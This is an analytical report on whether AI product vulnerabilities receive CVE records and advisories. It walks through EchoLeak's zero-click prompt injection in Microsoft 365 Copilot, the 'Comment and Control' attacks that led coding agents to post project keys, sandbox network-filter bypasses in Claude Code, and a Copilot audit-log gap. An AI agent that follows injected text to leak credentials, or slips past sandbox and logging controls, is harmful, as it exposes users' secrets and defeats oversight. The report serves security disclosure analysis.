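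The security company Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story headlines are scarier than reality* counts CVE entries by product instead of by keyword. Expel monitors over 1,250 entries for 50 types of vendor product, which makes its count easier to repeat but excludes any product that isn't on its list. Black Kite's *The AI Factor* cites 389 AI-related flaws that affect third parties to corroborate the Trend Micro figures. This is weak support because the count is less than a fifth of Trend Micro's 2,130 and measures something narrower.

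Comparisons with 2026 need particular care, because that year's surge in CVE records largely reflects the growth of software and the flaws that AI tools found in software of all kinds. FIRST's *Vulnerability Forecast Update* (2026) also treats software growth as a significant factor.

### EchoLeak, a flaw in a hosted assistant

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found CVE-2025-32711, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw mentioned earlier, and named it EchoLeak. They reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

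Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's emails, files and chats. With EchoLeak, an outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for the model. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could follow the instructions and send internal data to the outsider. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The finders' report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), classifies this as indirect prompt injection.

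Microsoft reserved the CVE ID on 9 April and, according to Information Security Buzz, fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. It published the record on 11 June, the day Aim announced the flaw. The table compares what customers could learn from Microsoft and from the finders. It draws on copies of the record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, and of Microsoft's advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

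| Question | CVE record and advisory | Finders' report |
|---|---|---|
| What could an attacker get? | "Information" | Chat history, documents that Copilot had fetched, names of users and organisations |
| How would an attack arrive? | Over a network, with no action by the victim | By email, from any sender |
| When was the service exposed? | No dates | "Until recently" |
| Could a setting have prevented it? | Not covered | None that the finders knew of |
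| Had anyone exploited it? | No | No customers affected, according to Microsoft |

The record for CVE-2025-32711 names the product and carries the tag for hosted services, but its one-sentence description does not use the term "prompt injection". Microsoft called the flaw "Ai command injection", and the record lists it under CWE-74, a broad class for injection flaws. An earlier copy of the record, in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists it under CWE-77, command injection. Anyone who counted prompt injection flaws by searching the descriptions for that term, or by looking for CWE-1427, the class for prompt injection, would therefore miss one of the best-known examples.

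The record now links to the finders' report, which supplies most of the missing detail. Aim was developing protection against such attacks, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger, but it reported that it knew of no affected customers. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, also lists no exploitation outside the research. Microsoft's advisory does not explain how the company ruled out exploitation, and without dates a customer would not know which period to check.

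The severity scores also differ, with Microsoft giving the flaw 9.3 ("critical") and the National Vulnerability Database 7.5 ("high"). Both agreed that the attack was easy and could seriously harm confidentiality. But Microsoft also judged that the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component, which alone would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6. It added a small loss of integrity, meaning that an attacker could alter some data, which brings the score to 9.3.

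The advisory gives "further transparency" as the purpose of the CVE ID and links to Microsoft's June 2024 announcement of its commitment on critical cloud flaws. In that announcement, Microsoft pointed to the word "or" in the CVE Program's recommendation, which makes either significant harm or a need for action by others enough for a CVE ID.

Under its earlier practice, Microsoft would probably not have issued a CVE ID for EchoLeak. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) describes the company assigning IDs to cloud flaws when it wanted customers or the industry to act. A count of CVE records could therefore have missed the same flaw, fixed the same way, three years earlier. Even the newer commitment might not have applied if Microsoft had rated EchoLeak only "high".

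Microsoft has issued CVE IDs for other Copilot flaws, including CVE-2026-26129 in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). In the advisory for another, CVE-2026-26164, Microsoft again tells customers that they need not act. That advisory and EchoLeak's record both have the same title as the first, so customers can tell the three apart only by number.

### What a low count can mean

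The number of CVE records depends on both how many flaws people find and what share of them CNAs record, so the count alone can't show how many flaws were found. A hundred records could mean that people found 125 flaws and CNAs recorded 80 per cent of them, or that people found 1,000 and CNAs recorded 10 per cent.

The number of flaws found also depends on how hard people look. AI-related records rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, largely because Google audited TensorFlow, its software for building AI models. Girnus and colleagues call this spike artificial. The flaws were in TensorFlow before the audit, and its users may have been better off once they could learn about them.

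Some organisations may prefer not to look for flaws in their own AI systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) describes a workshop where several participants felt that AI flaws attract unusual attention, which gives companies a strong incentive not to disclose them. The report adds that companies may invest too little in searching for them. These opinions date from 2023, when fewer vendors had rules for handling reports of AI flaws, but the incentive is plausible for any company that sells an AI product partly on trust.

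Some evidence suggests that records are missing. The software developer Simon Willison, in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, describes EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in "a dozen different products". Those products may not each have a separate CVE ID for the attack, and checking them would be a useful small test of how often such flaws get recorded. A single record can also cover several flaws. Aim describes its main EchoLeak attack as a chain of three distinct vulnerabilities, but the CVE list has one entry for it.

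The Chinese company Tencent accounted for 8 of the 35 AI-related cases in Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, a bounty programme that buys reports of flaws in other companies' products, and Girnus and colleagues suggest that Western databases may underrepresent Chinese AI platforms. With so few cases, though, one or two researchers with a particular interest in Tencent could have produced its large share.

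A better test would match bounty payments to advisories. A vendor would start with every report about its AI products that it paid for, merge duplicates, and remove those that led to no security change. It would then check whether each remaining flaw had an advisory and a CVE ID. If 140 flaws remained and 14 had CVE records, the CVE list would cover 10 per cent of them. The vendor could publish these totals without revealing how any of the flaws worked. The test would still leave out flaws that the vendor's own staff found and reports that it wrongly rejected.

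Researchers could use independent searches to estimate how many flaws a product has, including those nobody has found. Suppose two teams separately examine the same coding agent. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If it found the same proportion of all the flaws, the total is about 200 (40 × 50 ÷ 10). Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate will probably be too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. Comparing it with the number of CVE records would still show whether a short CVE list means the product is safe.

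Public discussions are a much larger but less precise source of data. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used keywords and a trained classifier to identify 312,868 security discussions about AI projects on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site where people share models. A discussion may be about a question, a false alarm or an already reported flaw, so this total can't be compared directly with the few thousand CVE records. Researchers could take a random sample, confirm which discussions describe real flaws in released products, and look for the matching CVE records.

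Researchers can also find security fixes that have no CVE ID by comparing old and new versions of downloadable tools, as Wang and colleagues did with encryption libraries. This method does not work for a hosted assistant such as Copilot, because outsiders have no copy of the old version.

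## Cases in which vendors paid a bounty and published no advisory

The CVE list doesn't show which flaws a vendor paid for and never announced, so most of what outsiders know about such cases comes from finders who later publish. On 15 April 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan published *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, which describes how coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub exposed a project's access keys after reading a stranger's text, and what each company paid.

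### One attack on three agents

People on GitHub discuss problems in issues and propose code changes in pull requests. On a public project, strangers can usually do both. GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, can start an AI agent when someone opens an issue or pull request. The agent reads the text to find out what to do, and it often has access to keys, such as the one that lets the project use a paid AI model. Guan wrote instructions into the text, and the agents followed them and put the keys where he could read them. He called this "Comment and Control", a play on the "command and control" servers from which attackers direct hijacked computers. His attack needs no such server, because the instructions and the stolen keys both pass through GitHub.

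Guan started with Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for security flaws. The tool copied the title of each pull request unchecked into the model's prompt and did not restrict which tools the agent could use. Guan could therefore use a title to make the agent steal keys and post them in its review as a "security finding". Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to get Google's Gemini CLI Action to post its own key in a public comment.

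GitHub's Copilot Agent was better defended. Someone on the project has to assign an issue to it, and GitHub removed keys from the environment where the agent ran commands, scanned the agent's changes for keys, and restricted network connections. Guan hid his instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display to people, then got past all three safeguards and obtained four credentials.

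Not every project that used these agents was exposed. By default, GitHub withholds a project's keys from jobs triggered by an outsider's pull request from a separate copy of the code. Guan notes that some projects override this default, but he doesn't estimate how many.

### What each vendor paid and changed

Most of the dates in the table below come from *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026). The bounty amounts and most of the vendors' replies come from Guan.

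| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | October 2025 | No published date | After the report to Anthropic |
| Payment | $100, November 2025 | $1,337, no published date | $500, March 2026 |
| Severity | 9.4 out of 10 | No published score | No published score |
| Change | Blocked one command, added a warning to the documentation | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt | Said it was exploring further restrictions |
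| Reply | The tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | Accepted the report | "a previously identified architectural limitation" |
| Advisory or CVE ID by 15 April 2026 | None | None | None |

The Next Web called Google's payment undisclosed, but Guan and Lyons both give the figure, and Guan is in a position to know.

Guan's first report to Anthropic showed only that the agent would run a harmless command. When Anthropic asked whether the method could also expose keys, he demonstrated that it could, and the company raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4. Anthropic therefore knew about the worst effect when it paid the bounty.

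GitHub first closed the report, calling the problem a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code, which contained a filter meant to keep keys away from the agent's commands. The filter didn't cover other programs running beside those commands, and these programs still held the keys. GitHub reopened the report and paid. Its phrase "architectural limitation" is only partly convincing. GitHub had built a defence against this exposure, and the gap in that defence looks a lot like an ordinary implementation flaw.

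The fixes at Anthropic and Google were also partial. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that Google had left the Gemini agent's tools unchanged, and that his method should still work against Anthropic's agent with different instructions. He had not attempted a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, but his prediction is plausible because Anthropic blocked a single command instead of allowing only the commands a reviewer needs.

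### Whether a warning in the documentation is an advisory

Anthropic now warns in its documentation that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and that people should use it only on pull requests they trust. It also recommends a setting that makes the agent wait until a maintainer has approved an outsider's contribution.

Judged as an advisory, the warning gives users good instructions, since the approval setting would stop a stranger from triggering the agent unnoticed. It also gives a rough idea of who is at risk. But it omits that someone had already used the tool to steal keys, that Anthropic had rated the problem critical, and that an older version lacked even the partial fix. The quoted warning also includes no advice to replace keys that an attacker may already have copied.

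The warning is also likely to miss existing users. Someone installing the tool for the first time may read the documentation, but someone who installed it in September 2025 has little reason to check it again. Advisories, by contrast, are dated, and users can subscribe to them.

In its later advisory for CVE-2026-54316, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50594* (2026), Anthropic explained how data could leak, confirmed that automatic updates had already delivered the fix, advised users without automatic updates to install the latest version, and thanked the finder. By that standard, the 2025 warning was useful safety advice but not an advisory.

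### Why a vendor might pay and stay quiet

None of the three companies answered Lyons's questions, and neither Guan nor the press quotes any of them explaining why they published no advisory. The quoted replies explain only how Anthropic and GitHub classified the flaw. Anthropic treated resistance to prompt injection as outside the tool's design, and GitHub called the flaw a known limitation that did not present "a significant security risk". The explanations below for the missing advisories are inferences.

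The companies may not have regarded the flaws they paid for as vulnerabilities. GitHub said that the report had "sparked some great internal discussions" and described the $500 as a thank-you. Guan's $100 matches the amount that Anthropic's May 2026 bounty rules allow for a report that leads only to a documentation change, so Anthropic may already have been following a similar practice. However, a company that gives a flaw a severity score of 9.4 can hardly maintain that it isn't a vulnerability.

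Doubt about whether prompt injection counts as a vulnerability probably contributed to the lack of advisories. The Next Web places such flaws in a "grey zone", partly because they come from model behaviour and the available defences are incomplete. It also cites an analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable. An engineer may see a problem that every product shares as a fact about the technology, not as something to announce about one tool. But Guan's reports concerned particular tools with particular settings, and an outsider obtained real keys.

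The partial fixes are a better reason for silence, at least for a while. An advisory normally names a safe version, and after November 2025 Anthropic may not have had one. Announcing an unfixed way to get people's keys would have helped attackers. But this reason no longer applied after Guan published the attack on 15 April. A notice could then have directed users to the approval setting that Anthropic already recommended.

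Companies may also have separate staff for bounties and advisories. A bounty team can close a report by paying the finder, but for an advisory, the product's engineers must work out which versions are affected, and lawyers may have to approve the wording. The three payments totaled $1,937, probably less than the cost of the staff time for one careful advisory. This explanation is a guess, because no source describes how these companies divided the work. SecurityWeek reported in an undated notice that Anthropic had hired Lindsey Cerkovnik as head of vulnerability disclosure, which suggests that the company now treats disclosure as a separate job.

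The vendors had no obligation to publish an advisory. The CVE Program only recommends disclosure. Anthropic was not yet a CNA in November 2025, though it could have asked another CNA for a CVE ID. *Even Claude agrees* reports a later dispute over a different flaw, in which an Anthropic spokesperson pointed to a public code change that "anyone can view". If the company considers such a change sufficient notice, it may not think it kept quiet.

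Finally, finders benefit from publication, and any harm it does falls mostly on vendors. These incentives can differ even within one corporate group. Microsoft's threat researchers published their report on exposed keys in Claude Code's GitHub Action on 5 June (Microsoft, 2026), although its subsidiary GitHub had issued no advisory for a similar effect in Copilot Agent. This isn't proof of a double standard, because the researchers and the Copilot engineers presumably work in different departments, and Microsoft has published CVE records for other Copilot flaws.

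### What Novee found in the same kinds of product

In August 2026, Elad Meged of the security company Novee presented a related set of attacks at the Black Hat conference. According to *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026), Meged tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the companies' own code repositories, with default settings. The vendors therefore could not blame the results on a customer's careless configuration.

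Meged found the same mistake in each product. One part of the software checked that something was safe for a limited use, and a later part relied on that check when doing something more powerful with it.

A researcher found three flaws in Anthropic's GitHub Action, each after the company had patched the one before. The first let an attacker run code despite 23 checks on commands. After Anthropic removed the agent's ability to run such commands, he extracted secrets through read commands that the agent could use without asking permission. The third flaw involved Hugging Face, where Claude Code could visit any page without permission and an attacker could encode stolen data in the public download counts.

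CVE-2026-54316 covers only the last of these. The record, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), describes the Hugging Face channel, lists the affected versions and rates the flaw 6.0, or medium. GitHub assigned the ID because Anthropic was not yet a CNA. In *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, Underhill (2026) gives this ID as the outcome of the whole disclosure process, and neither he nor Witts mentions an ID for the two earlier flaws. An operator who looks up the CVE could therefore conclude that Meged found only a medium-severity data leak, when he also found a way to run code.

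Google published an advisory for its flaw before the flaw had a CVE ID. The copy in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) is dated 24 April, nine days after Guan's post. The Hacker News (2026) reported the following week that the flaw still had no CVE ID. Earlier versions of Gemini CLI trusted a project's files by default when the tool ran unsupervised, and Google now requires users to review and set that trust themselves.

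| | Anthropic, CVE-2026-54316 | Google, CVE-2026-12537 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 17 June 2026 | 24 April 2026 |
| CVE record | 23 June 2026 | 24 June 2026 |
| Delay | 6 days | 61 days |
| Severity under CVSS 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| First fixed version | Claude Code 2.1.163 | Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and its GitHub Action 0.1.22 |
| Exploitation known to CISA at publication | None | None |

Google's record, MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), credits Meged and Devansh Batham. The flaw's severity is less certain than a score of 10 suggests. The April advisory also gives 10.0 under the older CVSS 3.1, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) lists 7.8 under version 3, so the assessors must have answered some of the scoring questions differently.

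OpenAI's response was closer to Anthropic's in 2025. In its Codex workflow, an attacker could write instructions into a file during one stage, and a later stage with more privileges would trust them. OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs and, according to Underhill, documented the file as an untrusted input. Neither Underhill nor Witts reports an advisory or a CVE ID. OpenAI had repaired a workflow in its own repository, so there may have been no product version to list. But Meged was concerned that other organisations had built similar workflows, and OpenAI's repair does not fix those.

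Red Hat opened an entry in its own tracker 55 minutes after the Anthropic record was published, as Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316 claude-code* (2026) shows. It also identified one of its products, OpenShift Dev Spaces, as containing an affected version of Claude Code, which a customer might not have guessed from the product's name. However, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* lists the fix as deferred and offers no workaround.

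### Why these flaws got numbers and Guan's did not

Severity doesn't explain why Meged's flaw got a CVE ID and Guan's didn't. Anthropic rated Guan's flaw 9.4, while Meged's scored 6.0. The scores may come from different versions of CVSS, but that is unlikely to account for a gap this large.

The finder's identity is also a weak explanation. Novee has security services to promote, and *Novee to reveal AI agent & Java flaws at Black Hat* (Mitchell, 2026) covered its talks in advance. Vendors who expect a conference presentation have a reason to publish their notices first. But Guan and Novee both reported to Anthropic through HackerOne, and Anthropic seems to have patched Novee's first two flaws without an ID. If Novee's reputation had been decisive, those flaws should have received IDs as well.

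The type of flaw explains more. The record for CVE-2026-54316 classifies it as an overly permissive list of allowed inputs. It lists prompt injection only as a condition, because an attacker first has to get text in front of the model. Anthropic could correct the list and name the first safe version. The same is true of CVE-2026-47751, a flaw in Claude Code's general GitHub Action. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-48540* (2026) dates it to 10 June. The flaw let an outsider steal the project's keys by submitting a pull request with a malicious settings file. According to Rapid7, version 1.0.74 fixes this by restoring the project's own settings before the agent starts.

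Anthropic could have described Guan's flaw in the same way, as a tool that copied an unchecked title into its prompt and let a reviewing agent run commands it did not need. Instead, Anthropic called it a lack of hardening against prompt injection. GitHub and Google also responded differently to similar flaws. Witts reports that Gemini CLI was meant to hide secrets from a program that could still read them from its parent program, which is nearly the weakness Guan found in Copilot. GitHub called the Copilot weakness an architectural limitation, while Google gave Meged's finding the highest possible score and redesigned how its agent decides what to trust. One difference may be that Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's own machines, so customers have nothing to update.

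A change of practice at Anthropic may also have helped. Two CVE IDs for related products in June, CNA status in July and a head of disclosure all suggest such a change. It did not happen all at once, because The Next Web had already mentioned three CVE IDs for Anthropic's Git MCP server by April. The evidence fits Anthropic becoming more consistent about assigning CVE IDs to flaws it could fix in a release, but it doesn't show whether the company would now assign one to a flaw like Guan's.

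None of the three April findings appears to have since received a CVE ID or an advisory. Google's April advisory covers the GitHub Action that Guan attacked, but it concerns trusted files and tool restrictions, and the later record does not credit him or his colleagues. CVE-2026-47751 affects a different Anthropic tool and is exploited through a settings file. A record could still exist with a vague description, like EchoLeak's brief entry, but an operator searching for Comment and Control would have trouble finding it.

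### How far to trust a finder's account

Parts of these accounts are easy to verify. Guan links to a public code change by Anthropic, the warning is in the documentation, and CVE records have exact dates. SecurityWeek reports that all three companies confirmed his findings. The private correspondence is harder to check, because the finder chooses which sentences to quote and the vendors declined to give their side. A missing advisory is also weak evidence of why a company didn't publish one.

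The coverage of Comment and Control relies largely on Guan's post and interviews, so the articles are not separate confirmations of his findings. The Next Web refers to flaws "already being exploited in the wild", but Guan demonstrated theft in tests and reported no attack by anyone else.

Finders compete for credit, which encourages broad claims. Guan calls his work the first public demonstration of one prompt injection pattern across three major agents. Daelman, in *PromptPwnd*, says the security company Aikido was first to identify and disclose a very similar pattern, which affected Gemini CLI, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, among others. Both claims could be true if read narrowly. Daelman also says the flaw affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. That figure comes from Aikido, which sells protection against such flaws.

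The biggest gap in the evidence is the number of cases nobody hears about. A finder who is satisfied with a vendor's advisory has less reason to complain, and one bound by a secrecy agreement can't complain at all. If a vendor paid for 100 reports of AI flaws, a finder whose flaw got no advisory could write an accurate post just like Guan's whether the vendor had published advisories for the other 99 or for none.

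## Cases in which vendors fixed a flaw without telling users

Anthropic and GitHub treated the flaws that Guan reported as limits of the technology, and the fixes were partial, so there was little to announce. Neither explanation applies to three other flaws, two in Claude Code and one in Microsoft 365 Copilot. These were ordinary defects, and the vendors fixed each one in a particular version or on a particular date, which is the kind of information a CVE record is designed to hold.

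### Two flaws in Claude Code's network filter

Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox, a confined environment that limits which files and computers a program can reach. The sandbox includes a network filter, which checks every outgoing connection against a list of internet domains that the user has approved. The filter is a useful defence against prompt injection, because an agent that obeys a hostile instruction still can't send a stolen key to a blocked address. Anthropic made the sandbox generally available on 20 October 2025, and the filter already had two flaws:

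- The empty-list flaw: if a user approved no domains, the filter allowed connections to every domain instead of none
- The hostname flaw: a specially formed server name could make the filter allow a connection to a server that the user hadn't approved

Neither flaw affected every user. The empty-list flaw exposed only users who had tried to block all network access, so it left some of the most cautious users unprotected. Guan, who also found Comment and Control, addressed his warning about the hostname flaw to users who had approved domains with a wildcard, which covers every address under one name.

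Anthropic fixed the empty-list flaw in Claude Code 2.0.55 on 26 November 2025, 37 days after the launch. The hostname flaw lasted until at least 31 March 2026, 162 days after the launch. By Guan's count, Anthropic released about 130 versions in that time, and any operator who had pinned one of them was running a filter that an attacker could bypass.

Accounts differ on who found the empty-list flaw. *Even Claude agrees* credits Guan with finding and reporting both flaws, while SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* credits a different researcher with the empty-list flaw. The advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), thanks the GitHub user bendrucker. Both may have found it, since Guan says that bendrucker reported it publicly on 18 November and that he reported it independently on 21 November.

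### A CVE ID for the library but not the product

The empty-list flaw received an ID, CVE-2025-66479. GitHub reserved the ID on 2 December, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) dates the record to 4 December, eight days after the fix reached Claude Code. The only product in the record is sandbox-runtime, the Anthropic library that contains the filter, so someone who searched the CVE list for Claude Code would not have found the record.

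Guan asked Anthropic for a separate CVE ID for Claude Code. According to *Even Claude agrees*, the company refused because "The root cause is in the library". Under the CVE rules, Anthropic had a good case for refusing a second ID, but the record should have listed Claude Code alongside the library. Without that entry, a scanner can warn a Claude Code user only if its inventory includes the libraries inside the product. Guan complained to SecurityWeek that the ID belonged to "a library most Claude Code users do not know exists by name".

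Naming only the library may also have lowered the severity score, which was 1.8 out of 10. The assessor judged that an attacker would need local access and high privileges, and could cause only a small loss of confidentiality. That judgment is easier to defend for the library alone, because only code already running in the sandbox can exploit the flaw. In Claude Code, though, an outsider may be able to get such code into the sandbox through prompt injection.

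OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes another sandbox failure, which left one of Claude Code's settings files unprotected, and this time the record names Claude Code. The assessor assumed a remote attacker with no account and scored the flaw 7.7. This flaw could do more damage than the one scored 1.8, so it should score higher. But an operator who works through flaws in order of severity would leave the 1.8 until last, even if that flaw had left a supposedly offline sandbox online for five weeks.

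### A second fix without a notice

The hostname flaw got no record, even for the library. Guan reported it through HackerOne on 3 April 2026, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an internal finding. After he published his research on 20 May, the company told SecurityWeek that its security team had found and fixed the flaw before his report. Anthropic had made the fix in a public change to sandbox-runtime on 27 March and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March.

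Guan does not dispute that timeline, but he gives 2.1.90, released in early April, as the first safe version. An advisory would normally have settled which version was the first safe one. Without one, operators can avoid the question by using 2.1.90 or later.

The release notes for both versions omit the fix. NewReleases' copy of the first set, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.88*, lists about 40 changes, including a repair to the Shift and Enter keys on Windows. Anthropic did include some security work in its notes, as NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90* lists stricter permission checks for PowerShell, a Windows command tool. Anthropic became more explicit about security work soon afterwards. Its *Changelog* names a command injection vulnerability in the entry for 10 April and labels three changes "Security" in the entry for 17 April.

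Anthropic announced other sandbox flaws. CVE-2026-25725 appeared in February, and on 21 April, three weeks after the hostname fix, the company published an advisory for a different sandbox escape. In GitLab's copy of the advisory, Anthropic tells users with automatic updates that they already have the fix and advises everyone else to update. It could have reused those two sentences for the hostname flaw. A similar flaw had already received a CVE number, CVE-2026-24052. It was in how Claude Code checked domains, and it allowed automatic requests to an attacker's servers.

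The hostname flaw appears to have received neither an advisory nor a CVE ID. On 15 June, Ecosyste.ms' *@anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime* listed only one advisory for the library, for the empty-list flaw. Corgea's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code* listed 27 advisories for Claude Code on 27 July, 26 with CVE IDs, and none matches the hostname flaw. Corgea's list omits at least one other Claude Code flaw, so it isn't conclusive. But Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets*, from October 2026, still mentions the accusation that Anthropic quietly fixed both flaws, and reports no later notice. Anthropic has been able to assign an ID itself since it became a CNA in July.

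Some users may have heard from a government body instead. Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT) published a warning, *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026), the day after Guan's research came out and 51 days after the release of 2.1.88.

### Whether a public code change tells users

Anthropic answered the charge of silence by saying that "anyone can view" the code change. The change is good evidence that the company had a fix a week before Guan's report, but it is much less useful as a notice to users. To learn about the flaw from it, a Claude Code user would have to know that the product contains sandbox-runtime, follow changes to that library, recognise this one as a security fix, and work out which Claude Code release included it.

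An attacker has more reason to make that effort than a customer does. The fix was also public for four days before 2.1.88 came out, so anyone who understood it could have attacked Claude Code users before they had an update to install. Mozilla had the same problem when it put Firefox's security fixes in public code before a release.

The reply also weakens one possible reason for not requesting a CVE ID. The CVE Program's recommendation to assign an ID depends partly on whether the flaw has been disclosed. Either the code change disclosed the hostname flaw, which met that condition on 27 March, or Anthropic had not told the public about it. GitHub had assigned the ID for the empty-list flaw and could presumably have assigned one for this flaw too.

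Most people update automatically and are protected from future attacks, so Anthropic could more plausibly argue that they didn't need to do anything. But they can't tell from an update whether data left their machine between October and March. Guan advised people who had used a wildcard on a machine with credentials to treat the whole period "as a potential exfiltration event", meaning that someone may have copied data out. Neither he nor the press reported a real attack, but someone with valuable keys on such a machine would still have reason to check old network logs and replace the keys, and couldn't know this without a notice.

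Guan also argued that a sandbox with a hole is worse than no sandbox, because people without one know that they have no protection. He overstates the point, because the filter still blocked ordinary connections to servers that weren't on the list. But he is right about users who trusted the filter and so let the agent work unattended or gave it more valuable keys. His demand was fairly modest. *Even Claude agrees* reports his view that it can be reasonable for a vendor not to issue CVE IDs, but that "the advisory is a must".

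### Whether an internally found flaw needs a notice

OpenAI's policy on assigning CVE IDs excludes flaws that its own staff find through standard security processes, and there are reasonable arguments for this. A company that searches its own code thoroughly may fix hundreds of small flaws a year, and publishing a notice for each would make the important notices harder to spot. It might also make the company look less secure than a competitor that never searches. When staff find a flaw first, there is a fair chance that no attacker knows about it.

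The hostname flaw shows how easily that last assumption can fail. Guan's report reached Anthropic seven days after the code change. Whether he found the flaw before or after the change, someone outside the company knew how to get past the filter while many users could still have been running older versions.

Who finds a flaw also makes no difference to an operator's exposure, and the CVE Program's criteria for disclosing a flaw don't depend on it. A better test for whether to notify users is whether the flaw reached them. A flaw that staff catch before release has exposed nobody and needs no notice. The hostname flaw reached users in about 130 releases.

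To keep the number of notices manageable, a vendor could still leave out minor flaws that reached users. Leaving out the hostname flaw would be hard to justify, because users had set an explicit limit that the product did not enforce.

Anthropic's advisories suggest that it is more likely to publish a notice when an outsider finds the flaw. It thanks bendrucker in the advisory for the empty-list flaw and a HackerOne user in the April advisory. It also thanks a HackerOne user in a later advisory, reproduced by GitLab, for a sandbox escape fixed in version 2.1.163. Anthropic says its own staff found the hostname flaw, which has no advisory. These few cases don't establish a rule, but outside finders want credit and can publish on their own, whereas employees usually can't. Because Anthropic closed Guan's report as a duplicate, it had no outside finder to thank.

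### The gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

When Microsoft fixed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log, customers did not have to install an update, but their old logs might have been wrong.

An audit log records who did what with an organisation's data. Companies use it to investigate leaks, comply with privacy laws and provide evidence in lawsuits. When an employee asks Copilot to summarise a file, the log should name that file. Microsoft creates these entries automatically for any organisation that has auditing switched on, so customers have little reason to test them.

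On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that some entries were missing from Copilot's audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes the problem. If an employee worded a request in a certain way, Copilot returned a file's contents but the log didn't show that it had read the file. Korman calls the log empty, while Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the gap more narrowly, as an audit entry without the file's name. On either description, an investigator could not tell from the log which file Copilot had opened.

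The flaw hid file access from the log but gave nobody access to new files, because Copilot can read only what the signed-in employee is allowed to read. An employee who planned to join a competitor could have used Copilot to go through confidential documents, and the log would not have shown it.

Korman came across the gap while testing a feature of his company's own product, and he concluded that it could also occur by accident. He had no screenshot of an accidental case because Copilot had shortened his chat history. How often it happened is therefore unknown, although Microsoft could presumably have estimated this from its own data.

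The flaw's start date is also uncertain. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the problem about a year earlier. If it was the same flaw and Microsoft had not fixed it in the meantime, customers' logs could have been incomplete for a year or more.

Korman reported the flaw on the day he found it. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, while Microsoft's reporting site still listed the company as trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that it would release the full fix on 17 August and that he could publish the next day. Office 365 IT Pros then tried a similar request, and the log listed the files again. This was a single test, so other wordings could still leave a gap in the log.

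### Microsoft's reasons for not assigning a CVE ID

Microsoft gave Korman two reasons for not assigning a CVE ID. It first said that it assigns IDs when customers need to take action, and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. That rule predated Microsoft's June 2024 commitment to assign IDs to critical cloud flaws even when customers don't need to act. After Korman pointed to the newer policy, Microsoft replied that it didn't apply because the company had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical".

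Korman accepts that the second reason fits Microsoft's policy but disagrees with the policy. Microsoft told him on a 14 August call that it had no plans to disclose the flaw to customers. He reports no separate reason for that decision, so the arguments about the CVE ID are the closest thing to an explanation. All of Microsoft's statements come from Korman's account, but he published specific dates and quotations that the company could have disputed.

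The weakness of relying on severity is that a severity rating reflects how much harm an attacker can do, not whether customers need to review anything after the fix. Microsoft gave EchoLeak, a critical flaw, a CVE ID even though customers had nothing to do. The audit log flaw got no ID, although some customers had good reason to act, because an organisation that had used its log to clear an employee of copying files might have reached the wrong conclusion.

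Korman argues that the CVE Program's recommendation covers such a review, because the review is a risk assessment that only customers can make. For example, he says, companies subject to HIPAA, the US health privacy law, may rely on Microsoft's log to show that they control access to medical data.

If Microsoft had notified customers, they might have found some of the missing information elsewhere, even if they couldn't recover the log entries themselves. Office 365 IT Pros describes two other sources: the compliance records in users' mailboxes and a programming interface that retrieves the history of Copilot conversations. It is unclear how well these would have filled the gap, particularly as Microsoft seems to have changed the compliance records too. Even without them, a company could have told its auditors or a court that its log might be incomplete.

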